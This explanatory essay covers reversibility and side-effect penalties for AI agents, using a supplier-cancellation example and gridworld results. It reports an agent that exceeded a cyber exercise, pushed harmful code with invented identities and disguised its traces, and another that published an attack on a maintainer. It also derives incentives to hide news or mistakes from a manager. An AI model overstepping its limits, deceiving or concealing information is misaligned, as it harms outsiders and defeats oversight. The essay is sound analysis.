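The figures in this example are invented. The purchasing firm had agreed to pay C 10,000 euros, and D paid 11,000. If asked to give up the goods for a further 500 euros, D has an even chance of agreeing. Transporting them back costs 300. Reversing the sale therefore costs 1,800 euros: C's extra 1,000, D's 500 and the transport. The firm would lose 5,000 euros without the goods. The target is any state in which C again holds the goods for the firm, and γ is 1.

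| Supplier C | What C does after reading the correction | What the firm pays if D agrees | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | gives up its extra 1,000 euros and asks D | 800 euros | 0.5 |
| Indifferent | asks D if somebody covers all the costs | 1,800 euros | 0.5 if the agent may spend that much, otherwise 0 |
| Opposed | refuses at any price | – | 0 |

The agent sent the same email at the same moment in every row, with the same correction. Whether it could return to the earlier state depended on C's attitude, D's answer and the agent's own spending limit. A helpful C doesn't raise the chance of returning above one half, because C can't consent for D.

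C could make the return expensive without being hostile. The firm would pay up to 5,000 euros rather than go without the goods, so a shrewd C could ask for well over 1,800. The correction may even encourage this, since C can infer from an urgent message how badly the firm wants the order. Unlike a natural obstacle such as a storm, a seller who learns that the buyer has no alternative can raise the price.

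For the same reason, past experience may be a poor guide. An agent might have corrected twenty earlier mistakes with C without any trouble and put the chance of success at 0.95. In those cases, though, C may have had no better offer. (Colleagues who share a document run into a mild form of the problem when one of them wants to undo a change that another has since built on.)

An agent could go further and require a way back that works whatever C and D decide, but no such way exists if C opposes the agent. Alternatively, it could count an action as reversible only if its own side can restore the earlier state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) takes this approach, calling a side effect irreversible if the software that runs the agent and controls its tools cannot restore the earlier state alone. Its first example is sending an email.

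The advantage of this definition is that an action that counts as reversible stays reversible even if every supplier refuses to cooperate. However, it gives the same label to the unopened email in A's mailbox and the email that made the firm lose C's goods. A firm may accept that when deciding whether to let an agent send emails unsupervised, but the label doesn't help it decide which supplier to call first once the cancellation has gone out.

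### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, people outside an experiment had to react to AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing on a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent submitted harmful code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, to approve it.

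The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

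Because the maintainer refused the code, no version of the project depended on it. Its branch of the dependence graph stayed short, and removing it was about as simple as removing an unopened email from A's mailbox. If the maintainer had accepted it, other people could have downloaded and run it, and each of them might have had to clean up a computer that neither AISI nor GitHub controlled. AISI describes the margin between failure and success in several cases as narrow and dependent on human vigilance. The agent could not have known beforehand that its action would be so easy to clean up, since that depended on a stranger's decision.

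The removal still could not give the maintainer back the time spent on the submission, or change the fact that people had read the messages. Some of the reactions came from other agents, which found and used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left. Deleting the accounts prevents further use but does not undo what the later agents did with them. The agent also edited some of its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so the public page was no longer the accurate history that causal rollback needs. AISI's own transcripts of the runs had to serve as that history instead.

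*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, examined how the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, reasoned about these people, who had no part in the exercise. In simulated copies of the test, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated too. If it had been right, restoring a saved state of the simulation would have undone every reaction. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so better knowledge of who was real would not have been enough on its own to prevent the attacks.

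### A post, a truce and a withdrawn article

The reactions went much further in the second case. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a small performance improvement to it. The project requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code, so closing the request was routine, according to Shambaugh's account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The agent responded with a blog post attacking him by name.

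A second post followed quickly. The Longterm Wiki links to both the attack and the "truce", and both web addresses contain the date 11 February. Judged only by how soon the agent changed course, this would compare well with the twenty minutes in the supplier example, given how long blog posts usually stay up.

But people had started to respond. Shambaugh published his own account, and by 12 February other writers were discussing it, including Willison (2026) in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. On 13 February the technology magazine Ars Technica ran an article about the affair that contained quotations Shambaugh had never said or written. He objected publicly and asked for a correction. By 15 February the magazine had withdrawn the article and published an apology, *Editor's Note* (2026), which attributed the invented quotations to an AI tool. It later dismissed the reporter, according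 to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

| Action | What somebody could take back | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closes the request | a maintainer could reopen it | the agent's post about him |
| The agent attacks Shambaugh in a post | its operator could delete the post | his reply and the press coverage |
| Ars Technica publishes invented quotations | the magazine withdrew the article | copies, readers' memories and the reporter's dismissal |

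Each party could reverse only its own action. The agent could not withdraw the magazine's article by calling a truce, and the magazine could not have made the agent's operator delete anything. Deleting the first post now would not undo any later event, just as correcting C leaves D with the goods.

The magazine's retraction had effects of its own. In it, the magazine told readers that the quotations were false and publicly confirmed that it had broken its own rules. The reporter then lost the job. One of the false quotations still appears in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, where Shambaugh had to reproduce it to show readers what he had not said.

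A dependence graph should not be used to assign blame. The article and the dismissal both depended on the agent's post, but the false quotations appeared in the magazine because a reporter used an AI tool and did not check the result. Nobody could have predicted that from the post. To work out in advance how reversible its post was, the agent would have had to foresee decisions that strangers made days after it had offered a truce.

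## Delayed reactions and the choice of comparison

The reactions to the blog post about Shambaugh came in over several days. To count such reactions in advance, an agent has to compare the future in which it acts with one in which it does something else, and it has to choose that alternative.

### Effects that arrive after the comparison

As noted earlier, the stepwise inaction baseline does not penalize an agent for setting a vase on a conveyor belt if the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is intact whether or not the agent acted. By the time it breaks, the comparison starts with the vase already at the end of the belt, where it breaks even if the agent does nothing, so the two outcomes are again the same.

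The comparison misses the effect of the cancellation email in the same way. Suppose the agent sends the email at 9:00 and supplier C sells the goods at 9:15. At 9:01, the goods are on C's shelf whether or not the agent sent the email. At 9:15, C sells them whatever the agent did in the last minute, so the sale is part of the baseline.

The repair is the inaction rollout, which runs both worlds forward with the agent idle and compares them at every later step. For the unreachability penalty, Krakovna and colleagues write this as

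d = 1 − (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · R(sₖ; bₖ)

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here sₖ is the state k steps on if the agent acts and then idles, and bₖ is the state at the same moment if it idles from the start. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1.

If reachability itself is undiscounted and the agent could still lift the vase off the belt until it breaks, R is 1 for the first two comparisons and 0 for all the rest, so the penalty is γ². With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.98, almost as much as the penalty for smashing the vase directly.

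A lasting effect that begins after n steps has weight γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, an effect that begins after 500 steps has a weight of about 0.0066, roughly 150 times less than if it began at once. If a step is a minute, 500 steps are a little over eight hours, so the effect of an email sent at closing time, which C reads and acts on the next morning, would hardly count.

A designer could raise γ to 0.9999, which brings the weight at 500 steps back up to 0.95. But more than a third of the total weight then falls on what happens after 10,000 minutes, or about a week, so the model has to forecast that far ahead.

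Rollouts also have a problem that no choice of γ fixes. Vika describes an agent driving along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, doing nothing keeps it moving towards the pedestrian. The rollout therefore penalizes the agent for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, as with the open front door, the agent gains nothing by undoing what it started.

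A correction is like the brake. With the rollout, the agent incurs the penalty for C's sale when it sends the cancellation. From then on the sale is the default, so preventing it does not remove that penalty. Under the plain inaction baseline, in which nobody ever cancelled the order, a correction that reaches C in time does lower the penalty.

### A forecast for every reader

To run a world forward with the agent idle, a program needs a model of what follows each state when the agent does nothing. In the comments under her post, Krakovna calls this a partial model of the environment, since it doesn't have to cover the agent's other actions. For the conveyor belt, the model is a single rule that everything moves one square to the right.

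For three suppliers, the partial model has to contain nearly everything that matters: when each of them opens the email, whether they believe it, whom they tell and what they do about it. Take only C, and only the sale. Suppose C has a fixed chance h of selling the goods in any minute after the cancellation, and that nobody can reverse the sale. With γ at 0.99, the rollout penalty is then

h · γ / (1 − (1 − h) · γ)

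The penalty is 0.83 if C typically sells within twenty minutes (h = 0.05) and 0.09 if C typically takes about seventeen hours (h = 0.001). The penalty for the same email differs ninefold because of h, which the purchasing firm has probably never measured.

The rollout also assumes that the agent does nothing further. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that under this assumption an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing. Likewise, an agent that emails a supplier a question cannot read the answer in the rollout. Lindner et al. suggest letting the agent follow its current policy in the forecast instead. That seems right for correspondence, though the forecast then has to cover how people respond to the agent's later messages as well as its first.

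### Silence as a message

"Doing nothing" is a harmless comparison in a gridworld because nobody there is waiting for the agent to act. In her AXRP interview, Krakovna said that inaction is usually well defined in toy environments but not in the real world.

Suppose supplier B reads the cancellation and writes back to ask whether the order is off. The agent does nothing. B knows from experience that this customer answers within the hour 95 percent of the time when it wants the goods, and 60 percent of the time when it doesn't. An hour without a reply is eight times as likely if the order is off (0.40 against 0.05). In the earlier example, after reading the cancellation, B put the odds that the order stood at 19 to 100. The silence lowers those odds to 19 to 800, so the probability that the order stands falls from 0.16 to about 0.02.

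Silence would leave B's belief unchanged only if the agent were equally likely to stay silent in both cases. Silence would convey the most if it came from a customer that always answers when it wants the goods. What silence conveys also depends on what B knows about the agent, because B can't tell a switched-off agent from one that is ignoring the question unless someone has told B which it is.

Once a person expects an answer, no comparison is neutral. B's morning goes differently under each of the three candidates, and each includes some belief that B has formed about the agent or about whoever would have had its job.

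| Comparison | What happens after B's question | What the agent can do without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | B hears nothing and concludes that the order is off | leave B in the dark |
| Nobody ever deployed the agent | B never got the email, or asks a human clerk and gets an answer | whatever the clerk would have done |
| The agent follows the customary policy | B gets an answer within the hour | whatever is customary |

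Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when the agent is already running something. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had noted an odd consequence for a car on a winding road. Because the default outcome is always a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A purchasing agent could be in that position every week. If orders lapse unless someone confirms them by Friday, then by Friday the comparison shows no difference between a mistaken cancellation and doing nothing.

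The second candidate is an older definition of inaction, in which the agent is absent rather than present and doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that these differ because an agent can influence its surroundings merely by being there. B wrote to the agent only because the firm had put it in charge of orders. This comparison removes that influence, but someone has to decide who would have done the purchasing instead, and the imagined firm grows less like the real one every month. Krakovna similarly objected that any baseline that starts from the beginning seems less relevant the longer the agent has been acting. She thought restarting the baseline whenever the agent completes a subtask would help, but she called that ad hoc.

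A customary policy is the best comparison for correspondence, because an unexpected silence counts as a departure from it. In the discussion under Krakovna's post, Alex Turner suggested a similar approach, in which a "dumber" policy is trained to capture what normally happens and the agent is measured against it. Lindner and colleagues consider using a policy that experts know to be safe, but warn that designing one takes time and is not always feasible.

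Krakovna raises the main difficulty in a reply to another commenter. The baseline is supposed to describe what happens by default, not what ought to happen. A custom usually mixes the two, and when the custom is bad, using it as the baseline hides the harm of following it. If buyers in some trade routinely invent deadlines to hurry their suppliers, an agent that did the same would be measured as having no impact.

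### The diner and the sushi

The baseline also determines how the agent treats changes that other people make. The Sushi environment tests this in a gridworld where a diner waits for a dish at the end of a conveyor belt. The belt moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses none for taking steps. It can reach the goal just as fast whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt on the way.

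As in the Box tests, Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of measure and baseline, training each agent for 10,000 episodes.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | leaves the sushi | leaves the sushi | leaves the sushi |
| Relative reachability | takes the sushi away | leaves the sushi | leaves the sushi |
| Attainable utility | takes the sushi away | leaves the sushi | leaves the sushi |

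The two combinations that interfered scored 0 on a scale where removing the sushi scores 0 and leaving it alone scores 1. Every combination with either inaction baseline scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to touch the sushi and usually didn't. The experimenters tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 for each combination and kept the one that scored best, so poor tuning doesn't explain the failures.

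The agents interfered because eating is irreversible. Once the sushi is eaten, the agent can't reach any state that contains it, so a comparison with the starting state penalizes the agent for the loss. The unreachability measure avoided this problem only because its penalty was stuck at the maximum, as described earlier.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) tested a version in which the agent had to take a longer route to interfere. An agent with a bonus for the tasks it could still do afterwards took the longer route and removed the dish in every episode. An agent whose bonus covered only tasks that would have remained possible by default never removed it. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode with the first bonus and 0.05 times with the second.

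The same paper defines the fault formally. The agent has an incentive to interfere if any policy would earn more than the baseline policy from the safety term alone, without the task reward. The proof that the improved bonus creates no such incentive covers only deterministic worlds.

The paper's appendix shows why it matters that people are not deterministic. Suppose a person comes into the room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should let this happen in those cases and shouldn't break the vase itself in the other nine, so it needs to know which case it is in, not just the average over all ten. In a simulation, the designer can fix the random seed, the number from which the program generates all its chance events, and replay the same episode without the agent's interference. Outside a simulation, nobody can replay supplier C's morning to see what would have happened without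 the agent.

### Paying the agent to keep people ignorant

Now replace the meal with a piece of news. What follows is a derivation from the relative reachability formula, not an experimental result.

Supplier A has written to tell the purchasing firm that its prices will rise. The letter is in an inbox that the agent sorts and a manager will later read. The agent could archive the letter before she sees it, without hurting its task. Suppose the state records whether the manager knows about the rise. Until she learns of it, both states are reachable, but afterwards only the state in which she knows is reachable, because no truthful message can make her forget it.

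With the starting state as baseline and γ at 1, the agent receives a penalty of 1/2 at every step from when she reads the letter. If β is 1 and 100 steps remain, the penalties total 50 points, equal to the agent's reward for reaching the goal in Sushi. If the agent archives the letter, the penalty is 0. The manager's new options, such as ordering early at the old price, don't reduce the penalty because the formula ignores gains.

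With several pieces of news, the penalty after the manager has learned k of them is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, as for broken vases. Unreachability would give a larger penalty, 1 for the first piece alone, unless some other irreversible change had already raised the penalty to its maximum. Such a change happened to protect the diner in Sushi. The manager might not have this protection, because a coarse state that leaves out irrelevant details also leaves out most of the changes that could provide it.

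The manager's ignorance illustrates a wider concern. In a note added to her AXRP interview, Krakovna warns that an agent with an interference incentive may try to control its environment to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options.

The obvious reply is to change the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The manager would then have read the letter, so her knowledge adds no penalty. This works as it did for the sushi, removing the reward for hiding the letter, but it doesn't discourage hiding it. The agent could bring back an archived letter, so the manager's knowledge is still reachable and relative reachability registers no loss. Only permanently deleting the letter would incur the penalty of 1/2.

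Knowledge that people get from the agent is still penalized. Suppose the agent notices its own mistake with the cancellation and considers telling the manager. If it did nothing, she wouldn't know, so under the stepwise baseline telling her is an irreversible change that the agent caused. It incurs a penalty of 1/2, while keeping quiet incurs none. Under the plain inaction baseline, there was no mistake to know about, so her learning of it is a second deviation on top of the mistake itself. Telling her then lowers the total penalty only if it averts a bigger loss, for example because she telephones C before the goods are gone.

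A designer could reward the agent for reporting its mistakes, which makes telling part of the task, or use the weights that Krakovna and colleagues propose for how much people value being able to reach each state. States in which the manager is unaware of a mistake would get weight 0, and states in which supplier B is unaware of A's price would get a high weight. Either remedy can work, but the designer then has to specify whose ignorance is worth preserving, which removes much of the appeal of a general penalty.

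### Butterfly effects

Even with a perfect forecast of an action's effects, we would still have to decide how far along the chain of consequences to count them. An email to supplier B may keep someone at her desk for four minutes, so that she misses one train and meets her future husband on the next. On AXRP, Daniel Filan raised this problem with Krakovna using the example of a butterfly whose wings change all the weather on Earth a year later. He said that probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately sending a hurricane into a major city should.

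Where small disturbances grow, any action soon makes the world differ in almost every detail from what it would have been had the agent not acted. A penalty that counts all these differences therefore penalizes every action. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the agent will then do nothing unless the penalty's weight is very small, in which case it no longer prevents real damage. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting, because it can trace more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues advise against the simple fix of making the agent predict less well, since it needs to foresee side effects to avoid them.

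Counting only predictable effects is closer to how people assign responsibility, but it can reward an agent for not gathering information. Suppose the penalty counts an effect only if the agent thinks it at least 50 percent likely. Before cancelling, the agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that C has another buyer waiting, in which case C will certainly sell. If the agent doesn't check, the sale is below the threshold and the expected penalty is 0. If it checks, there is a 30 percent chance that it finds a waiting buyer and then faces the full penalty for cancelling, so it does better by not checking. As with the forwarded email, averaging over all possibilities removes this advantage, but the penalty then counts remote consequences again.

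One option is to compare probabilities instead of single futures. Armstrong (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, counts an action as low impact if a chaotic and unpredictable process absorbs its effects. The email will change next year's weather, but not the chance of rain on a given day. The probabilities would change a great deal if the agent steered a hurricane, or if a cancellation raised C's chance of selling from 0.05 to 0.8. Lindner and colleagues recommend this approach but knew of no working version in 2021.

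Comparing only the probabilities of outcomes can miss side effects in cases where Krakovna and colleagues wanted a specific comparison. If a visitor would break the vase one time in ten, an agent could stop the visitor every time and break the vase itself in one out of nine of the remaining cases. The chance of a broken vase would still be exactly one in ten, even though the agent had interfered with a person and destroyed property.

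In 2021, Krakovna thought that penalizing butterfly effects and not penalizing them were both problematic. If the penalty excludes them, an agent that can predict them has a reason to use them to get what it wants. Penalizing them also creates strange incentives. On balance, she preferred that the agent cause none, even beneficial ones, because they make its behavior harder for people to understand. But she thought nobody had a good definition of which effects count as butterfly effects.

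Her example is an agent that gives Charlie apricots for breakfast, although he wants biscuits, because the apricots will eventually lead him to vote a certain way. If someone asked the agent why it did that, the true answer would make little sense to them. Training agents to act in ways that people can understand might therefore discourage such schemes, though she didn't know whether it would work. The agent would at least have to answer truthfully, since it could otherwise claim that it had run out of biscuits.

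## Weaker definitions of undoing that allow for other people

Nobody can restore the exact earlier state once somebody remembers the action, so a usable definition of undoing can't require it. A designer could accept a state that is close enough to the earlier one, or require a way back that works however other people respond. The definition could also be based on what people can still do instead of on states.

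### A state that is close enough

To define return to an equivalent state exactly, we can group states into classes, where two states share a class if they differ only in ways that don't matter. An action is reversible if the agent can get back to at least one state in the class it started from. The reachability formula stays the same, except that N counts the steps until the agent first enters that class.

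Armstrong's bucket of water example shows how much then depends on the sorting. A robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot can cross fastest by going straight through and kicking the bucket into the pool on the way.

How hard it is for the robot to undo the same physical kick depends on why the water matters to people. If they only want a bucketful of water, the robot can dip the bucket in the pool. If somebody balanced the water's salts for an industrial process, undoing the kick takes a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath that somebody's husband took before he died, the robot can't undo the kick at all.

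The robot can't guarantee safety by always walking around the bucket. Almost any action does great and permanent harm according to some possible set of preferences, so a robot that avoided all such harm would never move. Sometimes the robot must not kick the bucket, sometimes it may, and sometimes it should. Armstrong concludes that only human preferences distinguish these cases, and that any measure of reversibility needs some information about those preferences.

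Donald Hobson, a commenter, tried to avoid this conclusion by looking at consequences. Suppose one bucket is about to be emptied into the pool and an identical one into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts are wrong. A robot could tell these apart by how much energy its action would predictably affect, without knowing what anyone wants. That rule protects the reactor, but it would let the robot tip away the bath water. Still, the reactor example shows that two states belong in the same class only if their consequences also don't differ in ways that matter.

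Krakovna replied that a measure with no information about preferences might give the same penalty for kicking a treasured bucket as for kicking an ordinary one. She suggested putting that information in the penalty weight β, which would be low for a robot on its way to put out a fire, or in separate weights on states or goals. The designer need not ask anyone how much each state or goal matters, because the starting state contains clues. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been taking care not to knock it over.

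Krakovna considers an impact measure worthwhile as long as it needs less information than learning everything people value would. Armstrong agrees and adds that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact.

Turner thought the whole framing was wrong. He thought the purpose of an impact measure was to stop the agent from taking power away from people, so that they could still get it to do what they want. He did not want the agent to work out what it means for people to be minimally affected, and he saw no need to think about molecules. His robot would walk round the bucket, and he saw no real risk in that. Armstrong agreed about the bucket but replied that some tasks require the equivalent of kicking it.

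### The same sorting for three suppliers

The case of Supplier C's goods also has three versions. If C sold a pallet of standard bolts, it can fill the order from another pallet and the purchasing firm won't notice. If C sold castings made to the firm's own drawings, it has to make them again. If C sold the last surviving gearbox for an old machine, C can't replace it. The agent may not know which version applies, since that information is more likely to be in the engineering department than in anyone's email.

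Supplier A reads both emails together and ships the order, so it ends up in the right class under most sensible classifications. Supplier B still has the goods and an open order, but trusts the sender less than before. Whether that puts B in a different class depends on how often the firm buys from B.

Armstrong's buckets sort states by what matters to one person or group, but the emails reached people who would sort the same states differently. Suppose B's contact gave up a lorry booking after reading the forwarded cancellation. The purchasing firm doesn't care about the lorry, but the contact does. If two states count as equivalent only when they are equivalent for everyone, each additional person can split buckets but never merge them. With enough people, the requirement again approaches an exact return to the original state.

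Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, offer a version that needs no list of preferences. They describe a state by the facts that are true in it, and call an action rectifiable if the agent can always reach a state where everything that was true before is true again, whatever else has become true. In one of their test problems, rewinding a film makes "the film is rewound" true forever, so nobody can undo the action. But the action is rectifiable, because the only fact it removes is that the counter stands at zero, and the agent can reset the counter.

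This works if nobody wants to do anything that requires a fact to be false. Disclosures violate that condition. A's bargaining position depended on B not knowing A's price. The email that revealed it made "B knows the price" true and removed no other fact, so the disclosure counts as rectified before anyone has done anything about it.

### Reverse plans

In planning theory, the question is whether the agent has a way back in every relevant case, and the definitions differ in what "every case" covers. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, begin with the reverse plan. Take an action a and a set of states S. A fixed sequence of actions π is a reverse plan for a if, for every state s in S where a is possible,

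π(a(s)) = s

Doing a and then π always leads back to the starting state. This makes the action uniformly reversible, meaning that the same sequence works for every state in S. If S contains every possible state, the action is also universally reversible.

Daum and colleagues require less. They call an action undoable if it can be reversed from each state, even if different states need different sequences of actions. In one of their test problems, an agent switches off an instrument on a satellite. Switching it back on wipes its calibration, so the agent must turn the satellite towards a calibration target and then back to its original direction. The sequence that undoes the action therefore depends on where the satellite was pointing.

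The agent may not know which state it is in, so Daum and colleagues have the planner start from all the states the action could have led to. For each fact the action doesn't change, the planner records whether it was true beforehand. The undo plan can include observations and branch on the results, and it succeeds only if every branch restores every recorded fact. For the satellite, the planner took over four minutes to find a plan with 20 ordinary actions and 6 observations.

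The method suits cloud computing. An earlier tool examined 35 operations for managing servers on Amazon's cloud service and found that an administrator could undo all but one. The tool got this right only after someone added conditions that were missing from the model. Daum and colleagues' method finds those conditions automatically.

An agent can query a server for its settings. An equivalent plan for the cancellation would need to check whether B forwarded the email, which the agent cannot observe. Daum and colleagues also look for plans that work in only some of the possible states. Supplier A's case allows such a plan, in which the agent checks whether A has opened the email, deletes it if not, and otherwise gives up.

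### When the way back can fail

Reversing an action is harder when the reversing actions can go wrong. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window may break it, and nobody can mend it. The airing is weakly reversible because the agent gets back to the earlier state if the window doesn't break. Strong reversibility requires a policy that is guaranteed to get the agent back. If the window can break only in a draught, closing the door before the window is such a policy.

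"Guaranteed" allows for any number of attempts. If an agent tosses a coin that was showing heads, the agent can always get back to heads by tossing again until heads comes up. The toss is therefore strongly reversible, even though no fixed number of tosses is certain to be enough. This assumes fairness, which means that if the agent repeats an action forever, each possible outcome keeps happening.

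*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds a budget, k, for the route back. Weak reversal within k means that every outcome has some route back that costs at most k. Strong reversal within k requires a guaranteed route back that costs at most k even in its worst run.

In their example, returning a parcel costs a shopping agent 10 and every other action costs 1. Putting an item in the cart is strongly reversible with a budget of 1. To undo an order that has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and puts it back in the cart, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the parcel instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12, so this is the weak budget. But the item may sell out each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, so the strong budget has no upper limit. Canonaco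 and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a human before taking an action that has no acceptable strong budget.

They tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and found guaranteed ways back for 889. For 506 of these, the way back contained a loop, so there was no limit on how many steps it could take. The search considered only part of each problem, so it may have missed bounded ways back for some of the 506.

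### People as dice, people as players

All this work models whatever the agent doesn't control as random. The rest of this argument is derived by applying the definitions to supplier C, whose goods now belong to D. The target is any state in which C again holds those goods for the firm.

In the earlier figures, D had an even chance of giving up the goods for 500 euros. If D decides independently at each request, then at least one of n requests succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the sale is strongly reversible. But if D has already decided and the even chance only reflects the agent's ignorance of that decision, the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how often the agent asks, and the fairness assumption is false.

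D may also have a price. Suppose it would lose 700 euros by giving up the goods. It would then refuse 500 every time but accept 701. The firm loses 5,000 euros without the goods and has to cover C's extra 1,000 and 300 for transport, so it could pay D up to 3,700. An agreement is possible, but D, like C, can push the price towards the top of the range.

Finally, a cautious designer could treat other people as opponents. The guaranteed probability of return is then

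G(x; y) = max min P(the agent gets from x to y)

where the maximum is over the agent's policies and the minimum over everyone else's.

| How the model treats D | Can the firm get the goods back? |
|---|---|
| Decides by chance at each request | certainly in the end, after an unlimited number of requests |
| Has decided, but the agent doesn't know what | with probability 0.5, however often it asks |
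| Wants to make money | yes, for a total of between 2,000 and 5,000 euros |
| Opposes the agent | no |

If we treat everyone as an opponent, even A fails the test, because A might have had a better offer that morning and use the cancellation as an excuse. G is 1 for A only if the agent can remove the unopened email without anyone's help. This definition would therefore forbid almost all correspondence.

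Treating people as players with ordinary aims gives more useful verdicts. A and B want to sell, so both will probably welcome the correction, while C and D prefer things as they are. The agent can also change those aims beforehand. If the supply contract gave the buyer an hour to withdraw a cancellation, C would have a reason to wait before selling. But the agent has to know what each party wants, and it doesn't even know that D's customer exists.

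### Preserving options instead of states

Attainable utility, Turner's measure, replaces states with goals. Choose n reward functions, each representing something the agent might be asked to do, and let Vᵢ(s) be the most reward it could collect under function i if it started from state s. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues tested on the Box and Sushi gridworlds, the penalty is

d(s; b) = (1/n) · Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

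The penalty is the average change in how well the agent could do. Gains count as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power.

Krakovna has argued that options can remain open even when an action can't be reversed. If every choice leads to a branch that never rejoins the others, breaking a vase still makes it harder to satisfy a function that rewards the presence of vases.

Her argument fixes the problem in the example of the door and the security camera, where every act other than doing nothing got the same penalty. The penalty can instead be based on two reward functions. One gives 1 if the door is closed at the end of the episode, and the other gives 1 if a vase in the hall is whole at the end. Opening the door at the first step then gets no penalty, because the agent still has time to close it, while smashing the vase gets a penalty of 1/2. The camera's recording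 differs in every case, but neither reward function depends on it.

The repair fails if someone adds a function that rewards a recording in which the door never moves. Krakovna worried about the same problem on a larger scale, because functions chosen at random over real-world states would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, and the penalty would then track those arrangements. Turner replied that his functions score the agent's observations, not the state of the world, and that an agent needs power to do well on almost any of them. Using observations has a drawback here, since the agent never sees B forward the email.

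In the discussion of the bucket, Michael Cohen suggested that attainable utility might capture some of what people care about without anyone having to specify it. For most goals that use the bucket's contents, kicking it over is a setback about equal to the effort of mixing a replacement, so a mixture that is hard to replace gets a higher penalty than one that is easy to replace. This would distinguish the industrial bucket from the ordinary one. The penalty for spilling the bath water would still be low, because the water is easy to replace for every purpose except the one that matters.

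A more basic problem is that the sum counts only the agent's options. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter people can't. Likewise, after revealing A's price, the purchasing agent can still order from all three suppliers, but A bears a loss that the sum leaves out.

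### Rewards that count other people

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, count what other people can achieve after the agent has finished. This is the earlier version of the kitchen robot's reward, for people who see everything. In it, the weight α₂ multiplies a score F of the final state s, in which each person's value function V has a probability or share P(V). There are three ways to combine several people:

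- Average: F = Σ P(V) · V(s).
- Worst case: F = min V(s), so only the worst-off person counts.
- Losses only: F = Σ P(V) · min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state, so one person's gain can't make up for another's loss.

In one experiment, six agents all want to play with a doll, and each enters the room at a different point. The first to play decides where to leave the doll. If it considers the average effect across agents, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it considers the worst case, it minimizes the distance for whoever is farthest away. If it counts only losses, it puts the doll back where it was, because any move would hurt one of the others. If it considers only its own future options, it leaves the doll by its own entrance.

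The main experiment compared an agent that used the average with one that preserved only its own future options and one that preserved no future options. Each table cell gives the agent's extra steps, followed by the next person's.

| What the agent could do for the next person | Own reward only | Own future options | Other person's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| close the fridge so that the food keeps | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
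| disinfect the kitchen for someone with an allergy | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| put the salt where a shorter person can reach it | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| preheat the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The agent could safely count only its own options when the next person to use the kitchen resembled it. This failed when that person had an allergy, because the agent had cleaned the kitchen only well enough for itself. It also failed when the agent put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter person might not reach it.

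Too much consideration can make the overall result worse. In a workshop with a single key, a small α₂ led the first agent to return the key on its way out, which barely reduced its own reward and let the second agent work. As α₂ rose, the first agent began carrying materials for the second, and their average reward fell.

Another agent could walk through a neighbour's garden, but the neighbour lost 20 points each time anyone did. The agent went around the garden when the weight was 1. When the weight was 10, it gave up 50 points to put up a fence, which forced a third agent to take the long way too.

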